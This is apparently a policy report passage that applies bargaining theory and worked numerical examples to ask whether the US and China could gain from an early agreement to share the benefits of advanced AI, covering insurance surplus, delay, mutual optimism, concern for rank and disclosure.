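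Suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost the two states cA and cB, measured as shares of whatever is in dispute. State A will accept any share above p − cA, and state B will accept any arrangement that leaves A with less than p + cB. The bargaining range lies between these two points, so its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. Fearon noted that risk aversion widens the range and creates one even when war costs nothing. The Forethought model is this special case, in which only the risk matters.

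Overconfidence can also eliminate the range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If each of Fearon's two states is sure of winning, each expects $80 from war after costs, and no division of the $100 can give both that much. With linear utility and small costs, even mild overconfidence on both sides prevents a deal.

The same reasoning applies to an AI race with a 20 per cent chance that both countries lose everything. At even odds and with linear utility, each country expects about 4,000 units from racing. If an agreement removed the danger, the two would have 10,000 units to divide. Each would need at least 4,000 to accept the agreement, so there would be a surplus of about 2,000 to share.

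| What could happen without an agreement | Logarithm | Square root | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side wins, at even odds | 9,800 | 4,900 | 0 |
| 50% chance that neither wins | 8,586 | 2,650 | 0 |
| 20% chance that both lose everything, which the agreement prevents | 9,920 | 6,700 | 2,000 |

In the linear column, the surplus comes entirely from avoiding the catastrophe and is the same whatever the odds of winning. If the United States were 99 per cent likely to win a race that did not end in catastrophe, it would expect about 7,920 units from racing and China about 80, so an agreement that prevented the catastrophe would still save 2,000. The gain from insurance would almost disappear at those odds, because China would have so little chance of winning to give up.

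In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how a race could lead to war. They think racing would encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, leave them less time to think in a crisis, and make war over Taiwan more likely, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They find it hard to imagine a country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but a government might take the risk if it could see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

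The costs have to be very large to matter, because Fearon's cA and cB measure the costs of fighting relative to the value of winning, and the prize here is enormous. In the Forethought example, the two countries hold 20 units between them today. If a war destroyed all of that but left the winner able to claim the future, the loss would be only 0.2 per cent of 10,000. A government with linear utility might well think that worthwhile. Avoided costs would make up a large part of the gain only if war or an accident would destroy the future prize as well, as nuclear war or a permanent loss of control could.

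Countries might race to build AGI even if they expected to end up worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players who each expect a negative return from AGI, after allowing for the harm from misaligned AI and global ruin. Both go ahead anyway because letting the other go first would be worse. Ending such a race would benefit both players even if neither were risk-averse. But the paper concludes that a voluntary pause would probably fail, since both would still have the same incentive to move first.

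Some prizes are hard to divide, such as decisive weapons that only one country could control. Fearon suggests that states could then use payments, take turns or draw lots, and mentions Mafia bosses who apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) also argues that even when the issue is indivisible, there are agreements both sides would prefer to fighting. But drawing lots for control of the future would only spare the two countries a war. The loser would still end up with nearly nothing, so a lottery provides none of the insurance that the Forethought argument depends on.

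If the two governments promised each other fixed shares and kept racing at full speed, each would be insured against losing to the other, but neither would be any safer from war or a loss of control over AI. An agreement that only slowed the race would reduce those dangers but would not protect either side if it lost. To get both benefits, the governments would have to agree on shares and also change how they develop AI.

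## Why does the gain shrink over time?

Two governments can insure each other against losing only until both know who will win. Moorhouse argues that the gain from doing so is already shrinking before then, because the likely winner has less and less to fear. Even if one country is well ahead, both should expect the gain to be smaller later than it is now.

The gain shrinks on average across all the news that might arrive, but some news can make the contest closer and the gain larger. For example, if China overcame its shortage of chips, odds that favoured the United States would move towards even.

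### The proof

Governments that share the same odds and reason consistently can't expect those odds to drift in a particular direction. Suppose both put the American chance of winning at 80 per cent, but expect that after next year's news they will, on average, put it at 85 per cent. They would then already have grounds for saying 85 per cent, and should say it now. News can still move the odds a long way, but the possible rises and falls have to balance. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. With p again standing for the American odds, and E for the average over everything that might happen:

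E[p tomorrow] = p today

For example, odds of 80 per cent might be equally likely to rise to 99 per cent or fall to 61 per cent, because the average of the two is 80.

The proof also needs the shape of the surplus. In Forethought's example, it was:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

Plotted against p, this is a hill with a broad top. It peaks at 9,800 units when the odds are even, and its sides get steeper towards the edges. A move away from the middle therefore costs more than an equal move back would gain. Curves of this kind are concave, and Moorhouse confirms that this one is concave everywhere by showing that its second derivative is always negative:

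S″(p) = −16 (ln 10)² × (10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p)))

Jensen's inequality completes the proof. The average height of a concave curve at several points is never more than its height at the average of those points. Tomorrow's odds average out to today's, so the surplus both sides should expect tomorrow is no larger than today's. The formulas are Moorhouse's, and the figures below are this report's own calculations from them.

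| | American odds | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 80% | 8,409 |
| After good news for the United States | 99% | 879 |
| After bad news for the United States | 61% | 9,688 |
| Average after the news | 80% | 5,284 |

Bad news for the United States adds about 1,300 units to the surplus, but good news removes about 7,500. On average, waiting for the news reduces the surplus by 37 per cent.

This result holds for any utility function with diminishing returns, not just the logarithm. Any such function makes each side's certainty equivalent curve upwards as its odds improve, which makes the surplus concave. With square-root utility, the expected surplus in the same example falls from about 3,135 units to 2,428. With linear utility, the surplus is about zero at all odds, so it doesn't shrink.

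The cost of waiting depends on how much the news reveals and on how uneven the odds already are. Suppose the news is equally likely to raise or lower the American odds by five percentage points:

| American odds today | Surplus today | Average surplus after the news | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 9,778 | 22 |
| 80% | 8,409 | 8,237 | 172 |
| 90% | 6,016 | 5,586 | 430 |

If the two sides are equally likely to win, a few months of ordinary news would barely reduce the gain from an agreement. The same news reduces it about twenty times as much when one side already has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Governments that believe the contest is close can therefore wait a while without losing much, unless they expect something as abrupt as an intelligence explosion to settle it.

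### How much depends on counting resources

Part of the shrinkage comes from measuring the gain in units of resources. In the example above, the American certainty equivalent is 1,585 units today and will be either 9,120 or 275 after the news. Until the United States learns what the news is, it still has an 80 per cent chance of winning and still values its prospects at 1,585 units. The average of the two later figures is 4,698, about three times as high, because averaging them treats the government as indifferent to the risk between them. The case for an agreement, however, assumes that the government dislikes risk.

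The largest possible gain in the two sides' combined utility, by contrast, is about 3.4 at any odds at which both sides would accept an even split. Without an agreement, their average utilities, 4p and 4(1 − p), always add up to 4. An even split gives each side a utility of about 3.7, or 7.4 together.

On this measure, the gain is the same whether the odds are 61 or 80 per cent. At 99 per cent it falls to about 2.9, because the United States would insist on at least 91 per cent of the resources. The expected gain after the news is about 3.15, so waiting reduces the expected gain by 7 per cent instead of 37. Adding utilities has its own problem, since it assumes that a step up for the United States counts the same as a step up for China, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. But it shows that the speed of the decline depends heavily on how the gain is measured.

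The surplus can fall even though neither side has lost anything. In the earlier example, with a 50 per cent chance that neither country wins and each has 5,000 units, the surplus is 8,586 units. Now suppose the two governments learn whether anyone will win, but not who. If nobody will, each can count on 5,000 units without an agreement, and the surplus is zero. If somebody will, the odds are even and the surplus is 9,800. The average surplus is therefore 4,900, almost half lower than before. But if the governments would agree on an equal split in the second case, each ends up with 5,000 units whatever they learn, just as if they had agreed on it at the start.

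### A sturdier argument for signing early

It is safer to look at what each side would receive. Suppose the two governments in the 80 per cent example wait for the news before signing, and the agreement gives each its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. If the American odds have risen to 99 per cent, the United States gets about 9,560 units and China about 440. If they have fallen to 61 per cent, the United States gets about 5,120 and China about 4,880.

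The two governments could instead sign today for the average of those splits, which is about 7,340 to 2,660. Each would receive the same amount on average as it would by waiting, without the risk that news will reduce its share. Any two risk-averse governments would prefer that, whatever their exact utility functions. Showing this doesn't require measuring the surplus or comparing American and Chinese utility.

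This requires that the governments agree on how likely each piece of news is, and that the news would change the terms. The second condition was not met in the example where the governments learned only whether anyone would win, which is why waiting did no harm there. It might also fail in practice, if both governments regarded an equal split as the only fair one and signed it whenever both could accept it. Moderate changes in the odds would then not affect what either received, and delay would be dangerous only if the odds might become so uneven that one side would refuse an equal split.

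The previous section's split in proportion to the odds is an extreme case of the same argument. It gives each government what it would receive on average if both waited until the race was over and the winner took almost everything.

Economists have known about a version of this problem since *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) showed that public information can leave a whole community worse off. For example, if one farmer's land grows corn only in wet years and another's only in dry years, they can insure each other by agreeing to share whatever grows. If a perfect weather forecast arrives before they agree, the lucky farmer no longer has a reason to share, and the forecast does not increase the total harvest.

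Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people in this position would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had finished trading. After that the news would do no harm, because they would already hold the claims they wanted. The United States and China have no such outsider to pay. They learn a little more about who is ahead from each new model, chip factory and test result, so they must trade soon if they are to trade before the news.

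### Who gains from waiting

Both sides can do better by signing early, but only on some terms. The table compares the averaged split with a rule that halves the surplus whenever the sides sign. The figures for waiting are the guaranteed amounts that each side would value as highly as its uncertain later share.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sign today and halve the surplus | 5,789 | 4,211 |
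| Wait for the news, then halve the surplus | 6,996 | 1,466 |
| Sign today for the average of the later splits | 7,340 | 2,660 |

If the rule is to split the surplus equally, the United States gains by waiting and China loses. Moorhouse points out that with a fixed rule for dividing the surplus, the side that is behind wants to settle quickly and the leader has a reason to hold out, though one might expect the weaker side to delay in the hope that its luck will turn.

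China can solve this by offering more. Any split that gives the United States between about 6,996 and 8,534 units is better for both than waiting. Moorhouse appeals to the Coase theorem, the idea that parties who can bargain without cost will claim any joint gain. On this view, the leader's wish to wait affects the terms of an early agreement but doesn't prevent one.

In real bargaining, states often accept losses from delay to get better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must first agree on one of two deals and then keep to it. Each prefers a different deal, and each holds out, at a loss, until one gives in. The more the two states care about the future, the longer they hold out, because better terms benefit them for longer and another year of delay matters less to them. In one of his examples, where leaders discount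 the future by 10 per cent a year, an agreement takes a year on average in the slowest equilibrium. By the same formula, it would take ten years if they discounted the future by 1 per cent a year.

Fearon's argument implies that a power-sharing agreement that is supposed to last indefinitely would be easier to enforce than a short one but harder to reach. A state that expects to deal with its partner for decades has more to lose by cheating, which is why political scientists had generally thought that caring about the future makes cooperation easier. But a state that expects to be bound by the terms for that long also has more reason to bargain hard over them.

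Fearon's model allows only two deals, so neither side can offer a compromise. He acknowledges that when two states can propose any split and know each other's preferences, the standard models predict immediate agreement, which supports Moorhouse. When they don't know each other's preferences, long delays can return, because a state may have to hold out to prove that it can bear the delay. An early offer can also backfire. If China suddenly offered the United States 80 per cent of the future, American officials might wonder what China knew about its own programme and decide to wait for 90 per cent.

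Fearon gives an example of a leader holding out for a better deal. In June 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely. He concluded that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Dulles knew that the arms race was expensive but expected the Soviet Union to back down first. An American official could make the same case about computing power today.

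This case differs from Fearon's model in one respect that favours early agreement. Deals in his model remain available however long the states argue, whereas the insurance gain disappears once the winner is clear. He finds that states settle sooner when they have less time to enjoy the gains from cooperation. If both governments could see that time was running out, they would have a similar reason to stop haggling.

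### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Moorhouse's proof assumes that both governments agree on each side's chances of winning. Suppose instead that the United States puts its own chances at 90 per cent and China puts the American chances at 50 per cent. Each government thinks events will prove it right, so it expects the other's estimate to change but not its own. Each therefore has a reason to wait until the other becomes, in its view, more realistic.

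*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) analyses a negotiation of this kind, in which two parties bargain over a fixed sum that loses value with delay. Each is too optimistic about how often it will get to make the offers, which determines its bargaining power, but they learn as they negotiate. Both could work out at the start when they will settle, yet they never settle earlier, although both lose by waiting. They settle when learning has slowed so much that neither still hopes to persuade the other, which happens long before their opinions converge. If the parties are patient enough, the delay can be arbitrarily long.

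In this model, if both sides hold their opinions firmly enough, neither expects to change the other's mind, so they agree at once. Yildiz's *Bargaining without Common Prior* likewise finds that parties who will remain optimistic for long enough settle immediately. Delay becomes a danger when both sides are optimistic and expect the evidence to settle their disagreement soon. An AI race could easily produce this situation, since every major model release gives both sides new evidence. That evidence would also destroy part of what they were negotiating over, and learning might slow down only once the result was nearly certain.

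Deadlines create a related problem. Simsek and Yildiz (2014), in *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, show that optimism about future bargaining power leads parties to delay until just before a deadline, a pattern researchers have found in many real negotiations. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, Fearon recounts, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. Those negotiators knew their deadline, but governments won't know in advance the last day on which a power-sharing agreement is possible, so if they wait until the last moment they may well miss it.

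A permanent channel for negotiation might reduce the danger. In *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining*, Ortner (2012) models optimistic parties bargaining over a surplus that changes at random. He finds that wasteful delays can occur, but that the waste disappears if the parties can make offers as often as they like. Two governments whose leaders discuss the matter at a summit once a year can make offers far less often than that.

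### When waiting is right

The best reason to wait is that both sides may be more likely to keep a later agreement. During the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to allow inspectors onto its territory, and American governments said they could not verify an arms agreement without them. Reconnaissance satellites removed much of this obstacle in the early 1960s by letting each side monitor the other. According to Fearon, this made it possible to bargain seriously over the limits on missiles and missile defences in the SALT I agreements of 1972. He adds that another obstacle in the 1950s was that Dulles and others preferred to continue the arms race anyway.

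A modest improvement in enforcement can outweigh a large fall in the surplus. In the example where odds of 80 per cent will move to 99 or 61, suppose that an agreement signed today has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and that both sides are back with the gamble if it collapses. If waiting raised the chance of survival to 56 per cent, both sides would do better to wait than to sign today for the averaged split, and no other split signed today would be better for both than waiting. This assumes that neither side wins in the meantime and that the agreement is equally likely to survive whether the odds move to 99 or 61. A longer wait could break both assumptions.

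It is unclear whether enforcement will improve with time. Moorhouse hopes that advanced AI will enable new methods of verification and commitment, but concedes that an agreement signed early would have to rely on largely untested ones. *Law-Following AI 3* gives a reason to expect the opposite. It argues that AI systems that simply pursue their owners' aims would, by default, have incentives to break the law. This would make it harder for anyone to make credible promises before AGI about what they will do after it, such as a promise by two leading nations to stop racing and split the economic benefits.

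The governments could also agree in stages. Moorhouse suggests a first agreement covering only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and a commitment to negotiate the rest towards the end of that period. This would limit the damage from a badly designed agreement. But the later terms would depend on who had become stronger by then, so the governments would lose most of the insurance, and both sides might race to get ahead before talks reopened.

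Waiting is also right when the information would improve what people do and not merely reveal who wins. Hirshleifer made this exception to his own argument. If farmers learn next year's weather before planting, they can choose crops that suit it, and the larger harvest may be worth more than the insurance they can no longer get. Similarly, governments might learn which resources will be valuable, or how to build AI systems that stay under control. They could then have more to share or a safer future, which might make up for signing later. Such knowledge will probably arrive together with news about who is ahead, so it is hard to choose when to sign.

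If neither government is risk-averse (their utility is linear), each values an uncertain later split exactly as much as receiving its average share today. Neither gains from the insurance an early agreement provides, so both can wait for better information without loss, provided the race does no damage in the meantime.

News about who is ahead does not change the saving from avoiding disaster, which stays at 2,000 units in the earlier example with linear utility and a 20 per cent risk that both countries lose everything. News about the danger can raise or lower this saving, but does not change it on average, because the saving is proportional to the probability of disaster and its graph is therefore a straight line rather than a hill.

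The longer the countries race, the less they gain from an agreement that avoids disaster. If the 20 per cent risk is spread over four years at a constant rate, an agreement signed after two years would save only about 940 units, because about half of the danger would already have passed. A government that cares mainly about catastrophe therefore has a reason to sign early even if it expects no news.

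News about who is winning might even make this part of an agreement easier to reach. *Pretrial negotiations under optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2019) studies two parties to a lawsuit who are both too confident about the judge's decision. They may hold out at first, but they settle immediately once public information about the case arrives, because settling still saves them the cost of a trial even when both can see who would probably win. A China that knew it was losing and a United States that knew it was winning could still both want to avoid a war or a loss of control over AI, although China would have very little left to bargain with when it asked for a share.

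## Do real governments fit the model?

The case for an early agreement uses a model in which the United States and China each value extra resources less the more they already have, and both put the same odds on who will win. Real governments may differ from this model in several ways. Some differences only shrink the surplus from an agreement, while others leave no agreement that both sides would accept. Except where a source is named, the figures below are original calculations based on Forethought's example, in which the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser keeps 1.

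### Is the second half worth less than the first?

A small share of the future could make a country's citizens rich and healthy, but a government with a universal mission might want much more. If it wants everyone to live under its own political system, it values the second half of the world as much as the first, so its utility is linear in its share. Two such governments cannot both gain from sharing power unless the agreement also prevents a war or an accident.

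A deal is still possible if only one government is of this kind. At even odds, the government with the mission needs at least 5,000 units, half the total, but a rival with logarithmic utility will settle for 100, which leaves 4,900 to bargain over. The government with the mission might even want domination so badly that doubling its resources would more than double its utility, for example if its utility rose with the square of what it held.

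| First government's utility | Second government's utility | Least the first would accept | Least the second would accept | Surplus at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | Logarithm | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| Linear | Logarithm | 5,000 | 100 | 4,900 |
| Square | Logarithm | 7,071 | 100 | 2,829 |
| Linear | Linear | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Square | Linear | 7,071 | 5,000 | None |

Nobody knows which row describes the United States and China. Past behaviour is a poor guide, because no government has ever had to choose between a guaranteed half of the future and a 50% chance of all of it.

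### Caring about rank

A government might also judge its share against its rival's. Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about how far this prevents cooperation. In 1988 Joseph Grieco described states as "defensive positionalists" that want above all to stop others from gaining on them. An Open University text on international relations quotes his reason, which is that no higher authority protects states, so their safety depends on their power relative to others. It also quotes Kenneth Waltz, who thought that two sides would not cooperate, even for large gains to both, while each feared how the other would use its share.

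Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that this fear prevents cooperation mainly when only two states matter. If there are many, a state that turns down good deals falls behind the others that accept them. His reply doesn't help much here, because the proposed agreement is between the two leading powers.

Robert Powell's answer, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), applies better to this case. He argued that states worry about relative gains because of their situation, not because they value rank for itself. In his model, a state minds its rival's gains when the rival could use them to attack successfully, and stops minding when using force would do the attacker more harm than good. If he is right, the United States and China would care much less about rank once each was sure the other could not conquer it.

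Some of what looks like concern about rank may also be ordinary bargaining. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) points out that when two states divide something, every gain is relative, because whatever one gets, the other does not. A government that complains about its rival's larger share may only want a better offer.

To see how much rank matters, suppose that each government's utility is the logarithm of its own resources minus *w* times the logarithm of its rival's. A government ignores its rival if *w* is 0 and cares only about the ratio of its resources to its rival's if *w* is 1.

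| Weight on the rival's resources (*w*) | Least each would accept | Surplus at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.5 | About 950 | About 8,100 |
| 0.9 | About 3,990 | About 2,020 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 |

With logarithmic utility, concern about rank removes the surplus only if it is almost total. It reduces the surplus more if returns diminish slowly. With square-root utility, a weight of 0.5 on rank cuts the surplus from 4,900 units to about 1,870.

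In military matters the concern seems to be strong on both sides. In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Qi Haotian argues that each country hopes to use AI to shift the present balance in its own favour, not merely preserve it. He warns that they could "win the race but lose security".

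### Taking risks to avoid a loss

Governments may also stop being cautious when they think they are losing. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in the 1970s, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. They usually prefer a sure gain to a gamble, but will often gamble to avoid a sure loss.

A government will see an equal split as a gain or a loss depending on what it already regards as its own. If it compares the offer with the 10 units it has today, 5,000 units is an enormous gain, and with square-root utility it would accept about 2,550. If it believes it is owed world leadership, the same offer means losing half of what it expected. If the pain of a loss grows with the square root of its size, an even chance of losing all 10,000 units hurts as much as a sure loss of 2,500, so the government will demand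 7,500. Two such governments would need 15,000 units between them.

The square root probably exaggerates this effect, because the curve that Tversky and Kahneman later fitted to their experiments is much closer to a straight line. With that curve, each government would demand about 5,450 units, still slightly too much for a deal. An American government used to being first and a Chinese government that saw its rise as the return of a lost position could both think this way.

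There is little direct evidence about how leaders would behave in an AI race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led players in a short, simplified race to take more risks with safety. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the players risked only their own rewards, whereas a government would also be risking other people's lives. Rendall and colleagues think officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater risk of losing control over AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

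A country that is behind can also have sound strategic reasons to gamble. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country close behind a bitter rival cuts corners to get ahead. If the rivalry is milder, the country waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. Both kinds of gambling are reasons to make an offer before either government feels that it is losing, while an equal split still looks like a gain to both.

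### What leaders stand to gain

Presidents and party leaders would decide whether to sign, and their interests differ from their countries'. A concession would hurt a leader politically right away, while the resources might arrive decades later under someone else. Suppose she cares only about her own position, and rates total victory at 1 and defeat at 0. If her country has an even chance of winning, she will sign only if she rates her position after signing above 0.5. That rating may depend more on how her party and the public react than on whether her country gets 40 or 60 per cent of the resources.

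A leader may refuse any share if signing would remove her from office, however much the countries would jointly gain from an agreement. But a leader who expects to be overthrown or killed after a defeat has more to fear from losing than most citizens do, so she would accept a smaller guaranteed share than they would.

AI could also greatly increase what leaders personally stand to gain. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon cites a warning by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could seize power with AI systems loyal only to them. A leader with this ambition might be willing to share the future with a foreign rival. Half of the world's AI capability would be far more than he needed to control his own country, so the other half would be worth little to him. The gains from a deal would therefore be large, though his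 citizens might not want him to have them.

### When both sides expect to win

Even governments with suitable preferences may disagree about the odds. Political scientists speak of mutual optimism when each side rates its own chances more highly than its rival does. If both give themselves the same chance *q* of winning, and both have logarithmic utility, the surplus is:

Surplus = 10,000 − 2 × 10^(4*q*)

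| Chance each side gives itself | Surplus with logarithm | Surplus with square root |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 |
| 60% | 9,498 | 2,704 |
| 70% | 8,738 | 116 |
| 80% | 6,830 | None |
| 90% | 2,038 | None |
| 95% | None | None |

With logarithmic utility, the two governments could each put their chances of winning the race as high as about 92 per cent and still find a split they both preferred. With square-root utility, the limit is about 70 per cent. With linear utility, both can be optimistic and still agree only if the agreement also prevents a shared disaster. If the risk of disaster is 20 per cent, as in the earlier example, the limit is 62.5 per cent for each government's estimate of its chances of winning a race that avoids disaster.

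Two rational governments that saw the same evidence should reach similar estimates of their chances. In his work on the causes of war, Fearon argued that governments fail to do so because each knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. A power-sharing agreement would give each government another reason to lie. If the shares followed the odds, a government would gain 100 units by convincing its rival that its own chances of winning were one percentage point higher than the rival had thought.

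The Soviet Union tried a bluff of this kind in the 1950s, as Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would conclude that it was too far behind to compete. American officials believed him, but they responded by building missiles as fast as they could. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

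Governments hide their strength as well. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, avoiding both a regional arms race and a severe foreign response. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also cite research by Meirowitz and Sartori, which finds that states may keep their capabilities secret to get better terms, even when this makes war more likely. A government that planned to break an agreement later would have the same reason to look weak.

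A government may not have a single estimate of its own chances. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders in the same state understand the uncertainty differently. If generals put the odds of winning at 90 per cent and scientists put them at 50, whether the leader finds a split acceptable will depend on whose advice they take.

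### Turning disagreement into a bet

Disagreement about the future can also make an agreement more attractive. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe two people, Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake for them. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and everything to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27.

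An efficient policy is one that nobody can improve for one party without making it worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that when the parties share the same beliefs, such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed. Critch and Russell prove that when beliefs differ, the weights have to change as events unfold:

Relative weight = starting weight × probability the party gave to what has happened

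Influence therefore moves towards whoever predicted better, as though the parties had made a series of bets. One motivating example was two nations deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together or race to build their own.

Suppose the United States and China disagree about whether Chinese factories will match the world's best AI chips by 2030. China puts the chance at 80 per cent and the United States at 20. If both have logarithmic utility and start with equal weights, the efficient contract divides the resources in proportion to their current weights:

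| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips match the best | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Chinese chips fall short | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Each government thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8,000 units. Its average utility is 0.8 × log10(8,000) + 0.2 × log10(2,000), or about 3.78, the same as from a guaranteed 6,063 units. A fixed equal split would give it only 5,000. If the chips fall short, the American weight becomes four times China's. If something then happens that the United States had thought twice as likely as China had, the American weight doubles to eight times China's, and the American share rises to about 8,889 units.

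The extra value is partly an illusion, because the two governments cannot both have 6,063 of the 10,000 units. An outsider who thinks the two results are equally likely would value the contract at only 4,000 units for each government, because the bet brings back some of the risk that the agreement was supposed to remove.

The governments could also make the split depend on who wins. If each is 95 per cent sure of winning, they cannot agree on a fixed split, even with logarithmic utility, but they could agree that the winner will keep 95 per cent and give the loser 5 per cent. Each would value this contract at about 8,200 units, compared with 6,310 for the gamble, because it would expect to win and would still have 500 units if it lost. The loser gets much less when returns diminish slowly. With square-root utility and 90 per cent confidence on both sides, the best such contract gives the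 loser only about 120 units.

Such bets could create bad incentives. A contract that rewards the winner leaves both countries with a strong reason to race, and one that depends on chips gives the United States a reason to sabotage Chinese factories. Critch and Russell also note that the parties must still be willing to honour the contract once they know who has won the bet.

The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to change its own mind in response. Governments that bluff do not meet this condition. Betting would make bluffing riskier, though, because a government that exaggerated its confidence would be staking part of its future on something it did not believe.

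### Should rivals show their strength?

Evidence about who is ahead can correct mutual optimism, but it also removes the uncertainty that makes insurance possible. Which effect matters more depends on how much the governments initially disagree.

With logarithmic utility, the surplus is 2,038 units if each government gives itself a 90 per cent chance of winning. It would rise to 9,800 if inspections convinced both that the odds were even, and to 6,016 if inspections convinced both that the United States had a 90 per cent chance. Inspections would reduce the surplus only if they showed that one side was more than about 97.5 per cent likely to win. Two governments that already agree on even odds have no overconfidence to correct, so new evidence could only reduce their surplus.

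They might therefore do best with limited disclosure. A trusted inspector could tell both governments only that neither had more than an 80 per cent chance of winning. That would correct the worst overconfidence without revealing which was ahead, and would leave a surplus of at least 6,830 units. But it is doubtful that anyone could estimate the odds well enough to say this, or that both governments would trust the person who did.

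Openness also affects how dangerous the race is. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments can easily misjudge each other. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. But that ambiguous period is also when the two governments could insure each other against losing.

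Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model to find out when knowing a rival's strength makes a race safer. Two states have different levels of research capability, and each decides how much performance to give up for safety. The winner then uses the technology, which may cause a disaster that harms both. The result depends on decisiveness (how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning) and enmity (how much each side minds a rival's success).

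Knowledge of each other's strength has two effects in the model. States that discover a wide gap compete less, because the leader can afford to be careful and the laggard has little hope of catching up. States that discover they are close cut corners to gain a small edge. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's level of safety is:

Safety = gap in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

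If enmity is 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero with a gap of 0.9 or more, 50 per cent with a gap of 0.45, and 90 per cent with a gap of 0.09.

In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer than secrecy, because small leads are not worth much risk and a weak state that cannot see its rival's strength may cut corners needlessly. In one set of simulations with high enmity, secrecy became safer once decisiveness passed 6. At that level, a state with a performance lead of 0.2, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, wins about 77 per cent of the time. Races are safest when states do not know even their own strength.

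The space race shows how public information can speed up a close contest. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite less than four months later. Ignorance of a rival's progress sped up the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein said afterwards that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

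An AI race for a decisive strategic advantage would probably involve high enmity, because losing would be so bad, and might become very decisive during an intelligence explosion. If the model is right, it would then be dangerous for the two countries to learn that they were close. But the model leaves out the option of signing an agreement, which could change the result. Evidence that they were close would also show both countries that their odds of winning were roughly even, which is when they have most to gain from insuring themselves against losing. It would therefore be safer for them to exchange this evidence when they were ready to sign than to publish it and hope that negotiations followed.

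Some agreements may work only for certain gaps between the leader and the laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard promises not to pursue one technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for coming first are high, whether this pact can prevent a race depends on the size of the gap, so the two might have to reveal it before knowing whether a pact was possible. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

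### A government that doubts anyone can dominate

One government might think that nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A government persuaded by Fearon's arguments about nuclear weapons would see little reason to make concessions in return for protection against conquest. Fearon also objects that if people are free to imagine AGI doing anything physics allows, they can invent endless threats that no policy could meet.

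Chinese policy is at least consistent with such doubts. In the Tsinghua collection by Xiao and colleagues, Lu Chuanying writes that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He argues that the United States concentrates on improving the most advanced models, whereas China mainly tries to spread AI through its industry and public services without relying entirely on a single breakthrough. This is one scholar's interpretation, and a government could follow such a strategy while privately worrying about an American breakthrough.

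Suppose China sees only a 5 per cent chance that either side will dominate, with each equally likely to do so, and otherwise expects to have 5,000 units. It would demand at least 4,112 units with logarithmic utility and at least 4,858 with square-root utility. If the United States was certain that one side would dominate, at even odds, it would accept as little as 100 units with logarithmic utility or 2,550 with square-root utility. An equal split would satisfy both governments, but China would gain little from it and might not think the gain worth intrusive inspections or limits on its own research.

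If China expected to do better than the United States in ordinary competition, it might turn down an equal split. With square-root utility and an expected 6,000 units in a world without domination, it would demand at least 5,793 units. The two governments could still reach a deal, but the United States would have to accept the smaller share to insure itself against domination, which China thought would almost certainly never happen.

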